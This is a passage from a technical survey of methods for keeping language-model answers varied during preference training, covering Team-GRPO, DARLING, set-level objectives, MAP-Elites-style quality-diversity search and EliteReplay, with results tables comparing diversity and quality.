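For open-ended prompts, Gao and colleagues used the reward q(1 + 2D), where q is the quality score from a reward model and D is the distance computed from embeddings. They trained on 4,000 prompts from real conversations, tested on 400 NoveltyBench prompts, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Model | Distinct answers (of 10) | Set utility | First-answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
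| Starting model | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

Team-GRPO produced 1.91 more distinct answers with groups of two (95% interval 1.01 to 2.81) and 1.04 more with groups of eight (0.99 to 1.09). The second interval is surprisingly narrow for three runs and probably understates the uncertainty. Set utility was higher by 1.16 (0.52 to 1.80) with groups of two and 0.56 (0.32 to 0.81) with groups of eight. First-answer quality was about half a point lower with groups of two and 0.37 points lower with groups of eight, although both versions still scored well above the starting model.

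When Gao and colleagues prompted for the single best icebreaker question, the GRPO-trained model suggested asking what the other person was passionate about in eight of ten samples. The Team-GRPO model produced seven distinct questions in ten samples.

GRPO lost some of its diversity because it moved further from the starting model in the same number of steps. At equal KL divergence, Team-GRPO's lead in distinct answers shrank to 1.12 and 0.72. The training reward model and the benchmark's scorer belong to the same family, so Gao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge answers to 100 of the prompts. With groups of two, Claude counted 4.09 distinct answers for the starting model, 2.27 for GRPO and 4.36 for Team-GRPO.

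Correcting the estimator preserves diversity only if the reward gives diversity enough weight. When the weight on distance was reduced from 2 to 0.25 in groups of two, Team-GRPO's model gave only 3.18 distinct answers, about the same as GRPO's 3.10. At a weight of 1, it gave 4.01. Both methods used a weight of 2 for groups of eight, so the experiment doesn't show how much of Team-GRPO's lead GRPO could have closed with a larger weight.

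### Why DARLING still worked

DARLING also subtracts the group mean, yet in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* it kept all the distinct answers of its 8B starting model, while Gao and colleagues' GRPO run with groups of eight lost about a fifth. Groups of eight keep 3/7 of the mutual part of the bonus, so it cannot have cancelled completely in either case. Group size cannot explain why the two results differ.

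The distance measure and the form of the reward probably explain some of the difference. DARLING's yes-or-no classifier separates answers more sharply than embedding distances, which tend to be closer together. DARLING also multiplies quality by diversity, so an answer that duplicates all the others earns nothing, whereas under q(1 + 2D) it still earns its full quality score.

To compare these choices, suppose seven of eight answers recommend a dog, each with quality 0.8, and the eighth recommends a heron. The embedding distance is 0.05 between two dog answers and 0.35 between a dog answer and the heron answer. The last column shows the quality the heron answer needs before GRPO makes it more likely.

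| Reward | Distance | Reward of each dog answer | Heron quality needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| q · D (DARLING) | Classifier | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| q(1 + 2D) | Classifier | 1.03 | 0.34 |
| q(1 + 2D) | Embedding | 0.95 | 0.56 |

DARLING's reward favors rare answers so strongly that a large push toward variety remains after GRPO cancels part of it. Gao and colleagues' calculations are consistent with this. In groups of eight with the usual weight, GRPO reached 93% of the optimal objective with a yes-or-no measure of difference, and 70% with graded quality and embedding distance. Neither case quite matches DARLING's conversation runs, which combined a yes-or-no classifier with graded quality. Another calculation by Gao and colleagues, for quality times distance, gives 96%, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the simulated answers.

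The role of the standard deviation remains unexplained. DARLING kept far less variety when its developers divided by the standard deviation, but in Gao and colleagues' four-option test with groups of eight, doing so made the policy slightly more varied, lowering option A's share from 80% to 72%. The identity concerns only the mean, so it doesn't explain either result. The two projects also used different models, learning rates and KL penalties. Neither paper includes a direct test, which would train one model on DARLING's exact reward with both GRPO and Team-GRPO.

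### Scoring the set as a whole

Another way to avoid the cancellation is to give a whole set of attempts one score and compare it with the scores of other sets. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) multiply a set's average reward by its diversity (the share of attempts that differ in kind). Every attempt then receives its set's score, relative to the average for sets from the same starting point.

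Suppose three of four attempts succeed by the same route and the fourth fails by a different one. The average reward is 0.75 and the diversity is 2/4, so the set scores their product, 0.375. Four successes by one route would score zero, because Hamid and colleagues set diversity to zero when all attempts are alike. A failed attempt can therefore become more likely if it adds variety to a successful set. They intend this, because a new approach may need practice before it works.

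The experiments tested the method mainly on small agents in grid worlds, not on language models. On a task of finding and picking up objects, the method's agent succeeded in 63.2% of attempts, compared with 56.0% for the best baseline, which had a bonus for rarely tried actions. That baseline was slightly ahead on two of the five grid-world tasks.

*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) adapts this objective to language models. Sampling many separate sets would take a lot of compute, so the method samples one group of answers and forms smaller, overlapping sets from it. An answer's score is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average over all sets. A language model sorts the answers by strategy, and a set's diversity is the number of distinct strategies divided by the number of answers.

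A group of four answers, three correct with the same strategy and one wrong with a new strategy, contains four possible sets of three. The set without the wrong answer scores 1 · 1/3 = 0.333. Each of the others scores 2/3 · 2/3 = 0.444, and the average over all four is 0.417. The wrong answer's score is +0.028 and each correct answer's is −0.009, so training slightly favors the wrong answer.

Orney and colleagues tested the method on multiplication problems and on equations with unlimited solutions, where it found more than five times as many successful strategies as GRPO. On the equations, however, any new pair of numbers counted as a new strategy, even if the model found it the same way.

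In mathematics, Orney and colleagues compared Poly-EPO with GRPO plus a bonus for rare strategies, using the same judge for both. GRPO with the bonus fell behind the pretrained model with as few as 32 attempts per problem, while Poly-EPO's pass@k rose more with additional attempts. They attribute the advantage to rewarding sets that are both accurate and varied. The group mean may not explain the bonus's weakness, because Gao and colleagues simulated a similar reward, which splits a fixed credit among answers of the same kind, and found that GRPO lost nothing with groups of four or eight.

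According to Gao and colleagues, Poly-EPO's average update points in the same direction as Team-GRPO's, but Poly-EPO needs more samples than there are answers in a set. On GlobalOpinionQA, the two methods' final results were within 0.004 of each other with both four and eight samples.

*SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordinary reward for correctness and adds a diversity credit only after GRPO has subtracted the group mean, so the subtraction cannot cancel it. Each answer's credit is the group's diversity minus what it would be without that answer. A group's diversity is the average of −log(1 + m) over its answers, where m is an answer's average similarity to the others. In a group of two identical answers and one unrelated answer, the unrelated one gets +0.42 and each duplicate gets −0.27.

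Li and colleagues tested SetPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With seven samples per problem in training, the model found at least two different correct solutions to 415 problems with SetPO, compared with 351 with GRPO. On those problems, it found an average of 3.5 different correct solutions with SetPO and 2.3 with GRPO.

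## Quality-diversity search: keeping the best answer of each kind

A diversity reward computed within a group, or a score for a whole set, depends only on the answers sampled in that training step. If a good but rare kind of answer appears once, the policy may be updated toward it only once and never produce it again. Quality-diversity search keeps a lasting collection with one place for each kind of answer, and aims to fill every place with the best example found.

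### From novelty search to MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program makes random changes to candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. Such searches often settle early on a few similar solutions. In 2008, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search, which ignores quality and selects only for behavior unlike anything found so far. On deceptive problems, where apparent progress leads to a dead end, it sometimes found the best solution when searches that selected for quality failed. But users had no way to specify what counted as good. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) describes the algorithms that select for quality again. They look for the best performance within each kind of behavior and treat every kind as equally important.

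The algorithm that most of the later work builds on is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) set out in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user supplies a measure of quality and one or more descriptors, which are features that define what kind of solution something is. For a robot, quality might be speed, and the descriptors might be height and weight. Dividing each descriptor into intervals produces a grid, the archive, with room for one solution per cell. The search then runs as follows:

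1. Generate some random solutions and put each in the cell that matches its descriptors. If two fall in the same cell, keep the better one.
2. Pick a stored solution at random and make a modified copy.
3. Measure the copy's quality and descriptors.
4. Store the copy if its cell is empty or if it beats the solution already there. Otherwise, discard it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

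A copy often lands in a different cell from its parent, so a mediocre solution of one kind can lead to an excellent solution of another. Some cells stay empty, either because no solution of that kind exists or because the search never finds one.

The usual measure of success is the QD score, the sum of the qualities of all stored solutions, with empty cells counting as zero. Suppose an archive for short stories has three genres (horror, romance and mystery) and two tones (humorous and somber), which makes six cells. Four stories arrive in order, with invented quality scores out of 10:

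| Story | Cell | Quality | Result | QD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A ship returns without its crew | Horror, somber | 8 | Stored | 8 |
| 2. Rival bakers fall in love | Romance, humorous | 5 | Stored | 13 |
| 3. A village hides a grave | Horror, somber | 7 | Discarded | 13 |
| 4. Two strangers get locked in a museum | Romance, humorous | 6 | Replaces story 2 | 14 |

Story 3 scores higher than either romance, but its cell already holds a story with a score of 8. A search that kept the two best stories regardless of kind would have ended with two somber horror stories.

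The QD score combines quality and coverage, so it can rise while the stories get worse. Six stories of quality 3, one in each cell, would score 18. Two QD scores are comparable only if they use the same grid and quality scale.

### Language models as writers and judges

Early users of these algorithms had to program by hand how solutions were varied, the quality measure and the descriptors. This works for robots, but random changes to a story's letters produce nonsense, and no simple formula can distinguish a romance from a horror story. In 2022, Lehman and colleagues used a language model to vary Python programs that defined walking robots, though the descriptors were still physical measurements such as height and mass.

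Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, used language models for all three parts. Their method, QDAIF, prompts a model with a few existing texts to write a similar one. They then ask a second model whether the new text is good, and use the relative probability of "yes" and "no" as the quality score. They compute the descriptors the same way, with answers such as "romance" and "horror".

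In one task, the model wrote short stories about a spy and a politician, sorted by genre and by how happy the ending was. After 2,000 iterations, QDAIF's QD scores were significantly higher than those of four baselines. One baseline selected for quality alone, keeping only the highest-scoring texts as examples for the next prompt, and it did not significantly outperform methods that reused a fixed set of examples.

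The advantage was much smaller when people judged the texts. Averaged over three tasks, QDAIF scored 0.772 on a human version of the QD score, and repeated sampling from one fixed prompt scored 0.767. People also gave the fixed prompt's texts higher quality ratings (4.13 against 3.90). The automatic judge's quality scores were the least reliable guide to human ratings at the top of the range, between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had found phrasings that the judge overrated. Such errors persist in an archive because an overrated text keeps its cell until another text scores higher.

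In another experiment, GPT-4 wrote, rated and classified poems, using five genres and five tones. After 200 iterations, QDAIF reached a QD score of 130 out of a possible 250. Asking for 200 poems with no guidance scored 76, and repeatedly rewriting the same seed poem scored 99. But asking GPT-4 for a randomly chosen genre and tone each time did about as well as the best version of QDAIF, which suggests that search adds less when a prompt can name the missing kind of answer.

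### Learning the descriptors from similarity judgments

QDAIF selects for diversity only in the features its users name. A search over genres, for example, does not select for different narrative points of view. When Bradley and colleagues used the choice of hero, a spy or a politician, as the descriptor, many stories concentrated on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learn the descriptors instead. Their method, QDHF, shows a judge three solutions and asks whether the second or the third is more similar to the first. It then trains a projection that reduces each solution to a few numbers, z, which serve as its descriptors. If the judge picks the second solution, the loss is

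max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

where D is distance and m is a margin. With a margin of 0.2 and distances of 0.5 and 0.6, the loss is 0.1. It reaches zero once the more similar pair is closer by at least 0.2. Early solutions are often poor and unlike later ones, so QDHF collects new judgments as the archive fills, updates the projection and sorts the solutions again.

Ding and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm, where the true descriptors are the coordinates of the arm's tip. Sorted by those coordinates, QDHF's final archive had a QD score of 56.4, compared with 31.8 when they learned the descriptors only once, at the start. The best method without feedback scored 18.3, and a search that used the true coordinates scored 74.8. The result was less clear in a maze task, where QDHF's final archive covered more positions than the version that learned once but had a slightly lower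 QD score (22.5 against 23.7). In both tasks, they simulated the human judgments from the true positions.

QDHF then searched for varied images from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, using a model trained on human data to measure similarity. People preferred QDHF's images in 58.4% of comparisons and the best of a set of randomly generated images in 31.9%. They judged QDHF's images more diverse in 66.7% of comparisons and the others more diverse in 24.8%. The average distance between images also rose from 0.405 to 0.517, but this is weaker evidence because the same model measured the distance and guided the search.

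### Search that leaves the model unchanged

Neither QDAIF nor QDHF trains the generator. AlphaEvolve, Google's system for finding new mathematical results and algorithms, does not adapt its model either, as Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) note in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*. AlphaEvolve uses MAP-Elites, according to *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a page from the French computer science laboratory Loria. *Evolve to Inspire* (2025), which applies novelty search to image generation, gives practical reasons for not training the generator. Training requires access to the model's weights, can cost a lot up front and has to be repeated for every new model.

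However, QDAIF diversifies the archive and does not change the model. Its 2,000 iterations produce a collection of texts on one topic, but the model's answers to a new question come from the same narrow distribution as before.

Some training methods use archives to store problems or models instead of answers. *DéjàQ* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to evolve varied problems for a model to train on. *EvoPref* (2026) keeps a collection of differently trained models, sorted by helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty into a grid of 1,000 cells. Typically, 100 to 300 of the cells are occupied. Variety among these models does not guarantee that any one of them gives varied answers.

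### EliteReplay

In *ELITEREPLAY*, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) use an archive of answers to preserve variety during reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3.5-4B-Base to turn questions into SQL queries, the task Li, Zhou and colleagues used to test forward KL. Queries with different structures can answer the same question. For example, a query to find the rarest element in non-carcinogenic molecules can join the atom and molecule tables, or it can first list the relevant molecules in a nested query and then count their atoms.

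EliteReplay builds its archive before training, using 1,000 of the 5,000 training questions:

1. Sample eight queries per question from the starting model and keep the correct ones.
2. Have a larger model, the labeler, read examples of correct queries and draw up a list of possible approaches. The list had 24 entries. Each question gets its own archive, in which a cell is a combination of an approach and structural features such as joins.
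3. Choose a plausible approach that the question's archive lacks. Show the starting model a correct query, preferably one with a different approach, and ask for a new query that uses the chosen one.
4. Run the new query. If its result matches the reference answer, file it under the approach it actually used. It can fill an empty cell or replace a longer query.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 in eight rounds of eight attempts per question.

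The checker scores all correct queries equally, so length decides which one stays in a cell. The initial samples filled 1,132 cells across all questions, and the full search, with 72,000 candidates, filled 2,708. From these cells, Moussa and colleagues selected 1,500 queries for training, covering 780 questions with an average of just under two queries each.

During training, the archive stays fixed and the loss is

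(1 − μ) · GRPO loss + μ · average of [ −log π(y) / length of y ]

where the average is over stored queries y, and μ = 0.05. Each of the 100 steps combines 128 stored queries with eight new answers to each of 128 questions. The second term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the sampling balances questions and cells so that common approaches do not dominate. Each stored query appears about eight or nine times over the whole run. Since this term is separate from the reward, subtracting the group mean cannot cancel it. After training, the policy answers questions directly, without consulting the archive.

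The baselines were GRPO, SetPO, the forward KL version of DPH-RL, and MaxRL, which divides GRPO's scores by the group's mean reward to give hard questions more weight. Moussa and colleagues counted strategies with a fixed program that compares the structure of queries, so the evaluation did not use the labeler that guided the search. The table compares EliteReplay with the best baseline on each measure. The training questions came from BIRD, while Spider uses different databases.

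| Measure | Starting model | Best baseline | EliteReplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD, pass@1 | 25.3% | about 56% | 52.5% |
| BIRD, pass@128 | 73.6% | 73.7% | 74.8% |
| BIRD, correct strategies in 128 samples | | 6.2 | 9.1 |
| BIRD, starting model's strategies retained | | 39% | 62% |
| Spider, pass@1 | | 76.2% | 78.6% |
| Spider, pass@128 | | 86.9% | 93.2% |
| Spider, correct strategies in 128 samples | | 5.3 | 9.4 |
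| Spider, starting model's strategies retained | | 37% | 60% |

On BIRD, EliteReplay lost a few points of single-attempt accuracy, and its pass@128 lead over MaxRL was only about 17 questions out of 1,534. But MaxRL used a third fewer strategies, a difference that pass@k does not measure.

Counting the strategies in 128 samples treats a strategy that appears once the same as one that appears often. If 127 correct queries use a join and one uses a nested query, the count is two, just as it would be for an even split. But two random samples would differ only 1.6% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. Moussa and colleagues therefore also measured the average structural difference between two samples, counting pairs with a wrong answer as zero. On BIRD, EliteReplay scored 25.9% on this measure, compared with 23.4% for the best baseline. This suggests that much of its extra variety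 comes from strategies a user would see only after many attempts.

The retention figures are also hard to interpret because even the starting model would not repeat all its own strategies when sampled again. A strategy with a probability of one in 128 has only a 63% chance of appearing in 128 new samples, so EliteReplay's 62% may be closer to the practical maximum than it seems.

The extra strategies were useful when a question had two valid meanings. A request for the average earnings of all poker players, for example, could mean calculating an average from individual earnings or looking up one already stored in the database. On a test of 500 such questions, 128 samples per question included correct queries for both meanings on 27.0% of questions with EliteReplay, 14.2% with the best baseline and 4.2% with GRPO. The figure for the starting model was 37.0%, so training with EliteReplay still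 reduced coverage.

EliteReplay also raised single-attempt accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 from 28.3% to 35.5%, although it trained only on SQL. Three of the baselines fell to between 25% and 27%. Moussa and colleagues suggest that replay limits forgetting, but less forgetting alone cannot explain why EliteReplay scored higher than the starting model.

### Whether variety in the archive reaches the policy

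To find out what the search contributed, Moussa and colleagues built a second archive from 72,000 ordinary samples, with no search for missing approaches, and again selected 1,500 correct queries. They also tried training on the original archive first and then running GRPO without replay. These are the results on BIRD:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@128 | Strategies in 16 samples | Strategies in 128 samples |
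|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | | 67.9% | | 3.0 |
| Archive first, then GRPO | 56.9% | 68.5% | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| GRPO with replay of ordinary samples | 51.7% | 75.6% | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| EliteReplay | 52.5% | 74.8% | 3.0 | 9.1 |

EliteReplay gained 6.1 strategies over GRPO. Replaying ordinary samples accounts for 4.4 of them, and quality-diversity search accounts for the other 1.7. The search did not improve pass@128 in this comparison. When models were trained only by supervised fine-tuning, using the archive instead of ordinary samples raised pass@128 by 8 to 9 points, but those models answered at most 37% of BIRD questions correctly on a single attempt.

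The second row shows that without continued replay, reinforcement learning removed the variety the policy had learned beforehand. The policy ended with as few strategies as one trained with GRPO alone.

The amount of replay may also explain part of EliteReplay's lead over DPH-RL. In this experiment, DPH-RL replayed only questions that the starting model had answered correctly in all eight attempts and then in one more. This left 301 questions with one stored answer each, while EliteReplay stored 1,500 queries. The run with ordinary samples is therefore a fairer test of the search itself.

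### Alternating search and training

EliteReplay finishes its search before training begins. *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (Surina, Mansouri and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvoTune, which alternates between search and training so that each new version of the model continues the search. EvoTune extends FunSearch, in which a fixed language model repeatedly writes new programs based on the best ones so far. EvoTune keeps its programs in several separately evolving groups, called islands, instead of a grid of descriptors.

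At each step, EvoTune prompts the model with two earlier programs and their scores, and the model writes several new ones. Periodically, EvoTune pairs better and worse programs written from the same prompt and trains the model on them with the forward KL version of f-DPO. Each training round restarts from the original model and uses high-scoring programs from the whole search, so the data don't come only from the latest version of the model, which may produce a narrower range of programs.

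Surina and colleagues compared EvoTune with FunSearch using three small models on three optimization problems, with 22,400 programs per run and ten runs for each setting. In all nine combinations of model and problem, the 50 best programs came closer to the optimum with EvoTune. In bin packing, where a program must fit items into as few containers as possible, Llama-3.2-1B's average gap on new test problems was 3.21 with EvoTune and 3.77 with FunSearch. For the traveling salesman problem, the improvements were below 2%. EvoTune also needs computing power for training, which FunSearch could have used to write more programs.

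EvoTune found more programs with different scores in every case. Forward KL also did better than reverse KL on quality and the number of different scores, though Surina and colleagues compared them only on bin packing with the Llama model. The number of different scores is a rough measure of diversity, because two unrelated programs with equal scores count once and two nearly identical programs can count twice. It also covers everything collected during a search, in which the prompts keep changing, so it does not show how varied the trained model's answers to one prompt would be.

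SOAR, a method from Pourcel and colleagues, alternates search and supervised fine-tuning on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer how one colored grid turns into another. The model writes a Python program for each puzzle. If the program is wrong, SOAR can still train on it by pairing it with an invented puzzle whose solution is whatever the program produced. This training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on the test puzzles from 14.25% to 36.25%.

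SOAR's programs became steadily more alike on puzzles it had solved. On unsolved puzzles, the embedding distance between programs fell after the first round of training and then leveled off. SOAR trained on both its best and its worst programs to add variety, but it had no archive that reserved places for different kinds of solution. Pourcel and colleagues suggest quality-diversity methods as a possible remedy. *Evolution Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends training for evolutionary search to 371 optimization tasks.

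### The costs of descriptors, evaluations and judges

More descriptors allow finer distinctions, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of descriptors, as Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) point out in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*. If each descriptor is divided into ten intervals, two descriptors make 100 cells and six make a million. In *LEVI* (2026), which evolves programs for scheduling problems, weaker descriptors produced the least varied archives. The most varied archives came from a version that began without a prepared set of starting programs, but many of their cells held poor solutions, and variety is useful only if the search also finds good ones.

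Finding the best answer of each kind usually takes many attempts. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) describe the large number of evaluations MAP-Elites needs as a weakness. EliteReplay's 72,000 candidates add about 70% to the 102,400 answers that its GRPO run generates, not counting the labeler's work. SOAR, which does not use MAP-Elites, makes 6,000 attempts per puzzle in every round. Running a short program to check each attempt takes little compute, but judging a story takes another call to a language model.

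Even a program can accept wrong answers. The SQL checker compares results on a single database, so two queries that would return different results on other data can both pass. For example, one of EliteReplay's example queries for finding the away team that scored the most goals in a match returns every team with the top score, while another returns only one, so their results match only when there is no tie. A search for unusual queries may collect more wrong queries that pass by chance than ordinary sampling does.

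Moussa and colleagues chose SQL partly because a query's structure gives a clear definition of a strategy. For stories, a language model would probably have to judge whether each one is good enough to store and which cell it belongs in, as in QDAIF. Replay would then train the policy to imitate any story the judge had overrated.

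## How much diversity each objective recovers, and what it costs in quality

EliteReplay's experiments count SQL strategies, Soft Preference Learning's measure embedding distance, and DARLING's count distinct answers to everyday requests. Results in such different units do not form a ranking. The objectives also differ in the part of training they change and in what they count as a different answer:

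| Part of training changed | Strings | Words | Meanings | Listed categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data | DivPO (probability), Diverse-NS | DivPO (word frequency) | ReDiPO, weighted DPO | |
| Penalty or entropy term | f-DPO, SPL, QEMPO, DPH-RL | | | |
| Reward | MARA, unlikeliness reward | | DARLING, DQO | IPS, GAPO, DivLM |
| Gradient estimate | | | Team-GRPO with embeddings | Team-GRPO with survey options |
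| Archive | | | | EliteReplay |

Measures toward the left take little compute but count rewordings as new answers. Measures toward the right are more exact but need an embedding model, a classifier or a written list. Some methods can use more than one kind of measure. A baseline in *Creative Priming* (2026) multiplies quality by diversity, as DARLING does, and can measure diversity with either embeddings or a classifier. It can also multiply by an answer's distance from a set of reference responses, which rewards the model for saying something the reference responses do not.

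### The recovered share

NoveltyBench is the closest thing these methods have to a common test. Let *start* be the starting model's number of distinct answers, *ordinary* the number after ordinary preference training, and *method* the number after training with the new objective. Then

recovered share = (method − ordinary) / (start − ordinary)

A share of 0% means the method kept no more variety than ordinary training, and 100% means it kept all of the starting model's variety. The AlpacaEval rows come from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, the MTBench rows from Samuel and colleagues, the Team-GRPO row from Gao and colleagues, and the MARA row from GX-Chen and colleagues. The last column compares each method with ordinary training, on the scale used in that experiment.

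| Model | Method | Start | Ordinary | Method | Recovered share | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unlikeliness reward | 5.28 | 2.08 | 3.53 | 45% | AlpacaEval −3.1 points |
| | DivPO | 5.28 | 2.08 | 4.34 | 71% | AlpacaEval −5.2 points |
| | DARLING | 5.28 | 2.08 | 5.49 | 107% | AlpacaEval +6.5 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Unlikeliness reward | 2.95 | 2.31 | 3.15 | | AlpacaEval −3.8 points |
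| | DARLING | 2.95 | 2.31 | 4.26 | | AlpacaEval +7.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DivPO | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 87% | MTBench −0.39 |
| | ReDiPO | 5.16 | 3.67 | 7.42 | 252% | MTBench +0.13 |
| OLMo-3-7B | DivPO | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | | MTBench +0.36 |
| | ReDiPO | 5.57 | 5.17 | 7.43 | | MTBench +0.26 |
| Qwen3-4B | DivPO | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | | MTBench +0.17 |
| | ReDiPO | 2.56 | 2.56 | 6.00 | | MTBench −0.07 |
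| Qwen3.5-9B | Team-GRPO, groups of 2 | 4.33 | 2.65 | 4.56 | 114% | First answer −0.53 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MARA, forward KL | 4.01 | 3.88 | 4.62 | | Test reward +0.32 |

Some shares are blank because ordinary training removed too little variety to divide by. On Qwen3-4B it removed none, so the share is undefined. On OLMo-3-7B it removed 0.40 distinct answers, but each of the two counts has a margin of error of almost 0.6. Dividing by that loss would give ReDiPO a share of 565%, and dividing by a loss of only 0.13 would give MARA 569%. The loss of 0.64 on the 70B model is probably also too small, though the paper gives no margins for it. For these rows, the difference from the starting model is more informative.

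Even the filled cells need care. The formula is equivalent to

1 + (method − start) / (start − ordinary)

so once a method ends above the starting model, its share grows as the ordinary loss shrinks. Gao and colleagues also ran GRPO with a smaller weight on distance, which left it with 3.19 distinct answers instead of 2.65. Against this better baseline, Team-GRPO's lead falls from 1.91 to 1.37 answers, but its recovered share rises from 114% to 120%. ReDiPO's 252% is uncertain for the same reason. Its denominator is 1.49, with a margin of about 0.7 if the errors in the two counts are independent.

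If ordinary training had found the policy with the highest expected reward, no other objective could beat it on that reward. Suppose the best answer to a prompt has quality 9 and four others have quality 8. A policy that always gives the best answer averages 9, while one that gives all five equally often averages 8.2. Team-GRPO's loss of half a point on the first answer looks like this kind of tradeoff. DARLING's more varied answers can score higher than GRPO's on AlpacaEval only if GRPO stopped short of the best policy or if GPT-4o, which judged the answers, ranks them differently from the reward model. The first is probably at least part of the reason, because over half of the gain came from changing how GRPO scales its scores.

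### DivPO in other researchers' experiments

The DARLING paper contains the most direct comparison. It trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four methods on the same prompts:

| Model | Distinct answers | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, creative | EQ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.28 | 31.9% | 7.1% | 636 |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 61.1% | 659 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 3.53 | 45.6% | 59.5% | 724 |
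| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% | 54.4% | 639 |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 68.8% | 905 |

DivPO kept more variety than the unlikeliness reward but had the lowest quality of the trained models on all three benchmarks. The comparison may overstate how much quality DivPO loses by preserving diversity, since part of the gap could come from the training algorithm. DivPO uses the DPO loss, while the other three methods are versions of GRPO. The table has no ordinary DPO run, which would have separated the two effects. In Lanchantin and colleagues' own test on general instructions, DivPO matched DPO's win rate.

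With both the 8B and the 70B model, the unlikeliness reward scored below GRPO on AlpacaEval but above it on EQ-Bench's creative-writing prompts (1,346 against 1,261 for the 70B model). He et al. designed it for proofs that a program can check, where a rare answer that earns a reward is certainly correct. A reward model can also give high scores to rare answers that are wrong.

Samuel and colleagues' re-test compares DivPO with the starting models instead of with ordinary training, so its changes of 0%, −6% and −4% look more negative. On the 8B Llama model, DivPO ended below the starting model in both papers (by 18% in one and 4% in the other) but well above ordinary training. On the other two models, ordinary DPO had removed little or no diversity, so DivPO had almost no loss to prevent.

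DivPO's quality was a clearer weakness on the Llama model, where it scored 60.4% on IFEval, compared with 64.5% for DPO and 74.3% for the starting model. DivPO damaged safety less than DPO did. Of the harmful requests that the starting model handled safely, the DPO model fulfilled 40, the DivPO model 23 and the ReDiPO model 7.

The unit of counting partly explains how these results fit with DivPO's large gains on personas and keywords. Counted in unique words, DivPO's recovered share is 139% on story keywords (at ρ = 30%) and 116% on general instructions (at ρ = 40%). Counted in distinct answers, it is 71% or 87%. One would expect this gap from a method that selects for rare strings, since some of the recovered words belong to rewordings of the same answer.

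The narrow tasks are also easier. Every persona prompt is the same, and the keyword prompts differ only in the story's title, so a model can learn one broad distribution of names or words and use it every time. NoveltyBench includes requests for jokes, recommendations, monsters and random numbers, and the model's variety has to carry over to requests that were not in its training data.

The results also depend on the settings. Samuel and colleagues used probability averaged over tokens, trained small adapters instead of the full model, and limited every method to the same number of pairs. The best threshold varied in Lanchantin and colleagues' own experiments, so a re-test with one configuration may not show DivPO's best performance.

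### Two more comparisons from 2026

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports a different ranking. It introduces MoDA, which trains one model to answer each prompt under six numbered roles, each assigned by a system prompt such as "You are role 3". An answer gets a bonus for its embedding distance from the nearest answer under another role, but only if its quality passes a threshold set from the starting model's answers to that prompt. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B with reasoning mode off. The two DARLING runs used different training prompts.

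| Model | NoveltyBench, embedding distance | NoveltyBench, quality | Accuracy on seven general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.224 | 4.58 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, MoDA's training prompts | 0.281 | 5.24 | 57.9% |
| DARLING, WildChat prompts | 0.335 | 4.00 | 62.7% |
| DivPO | 0.380 | 4.87 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.470 | 5.47 | 73.2% |

In this re-test, DivPO beats both versions of DARLING on general accuracy and, outside one set of open-ended prompts, on embedding distance. That set, which asks for ideas for scientific papers, gives the first DARLING run a higher average embedding distance than DivPO across all four sets (0.312 against 0.271). But the run's quality on that set fell to 2.33, from the starting model's 4.25. Its accuracy on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K also fell, from 84.5% to 63.5%. Nothing in DARLING's own paper suggests so large a loss, so the re-test may have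 used settings that did not suit DARLING.

MoDA's lead is hard to interpret. Its diversity depends on the role prompts, so a user who just repeats a question may not see it. The headline comparison also uses diversity measured with roles on one set of prompts, but accuracy measured without roles on unrelated tests. More than four-fifths of the accuracy gain came from two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. The starting model already scored far higher on both with reasoning on, so MoDA may have learned to answer in the expected format. With reasoning on, MoDA's embedding distance on NoveltyBench tripled, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

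In one of the paper's examples, MoDA made the answers more varied but introduced a new pattern. When asked for a well-received book, the starting model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but four of the titles contained "Night" or "Midnight": *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

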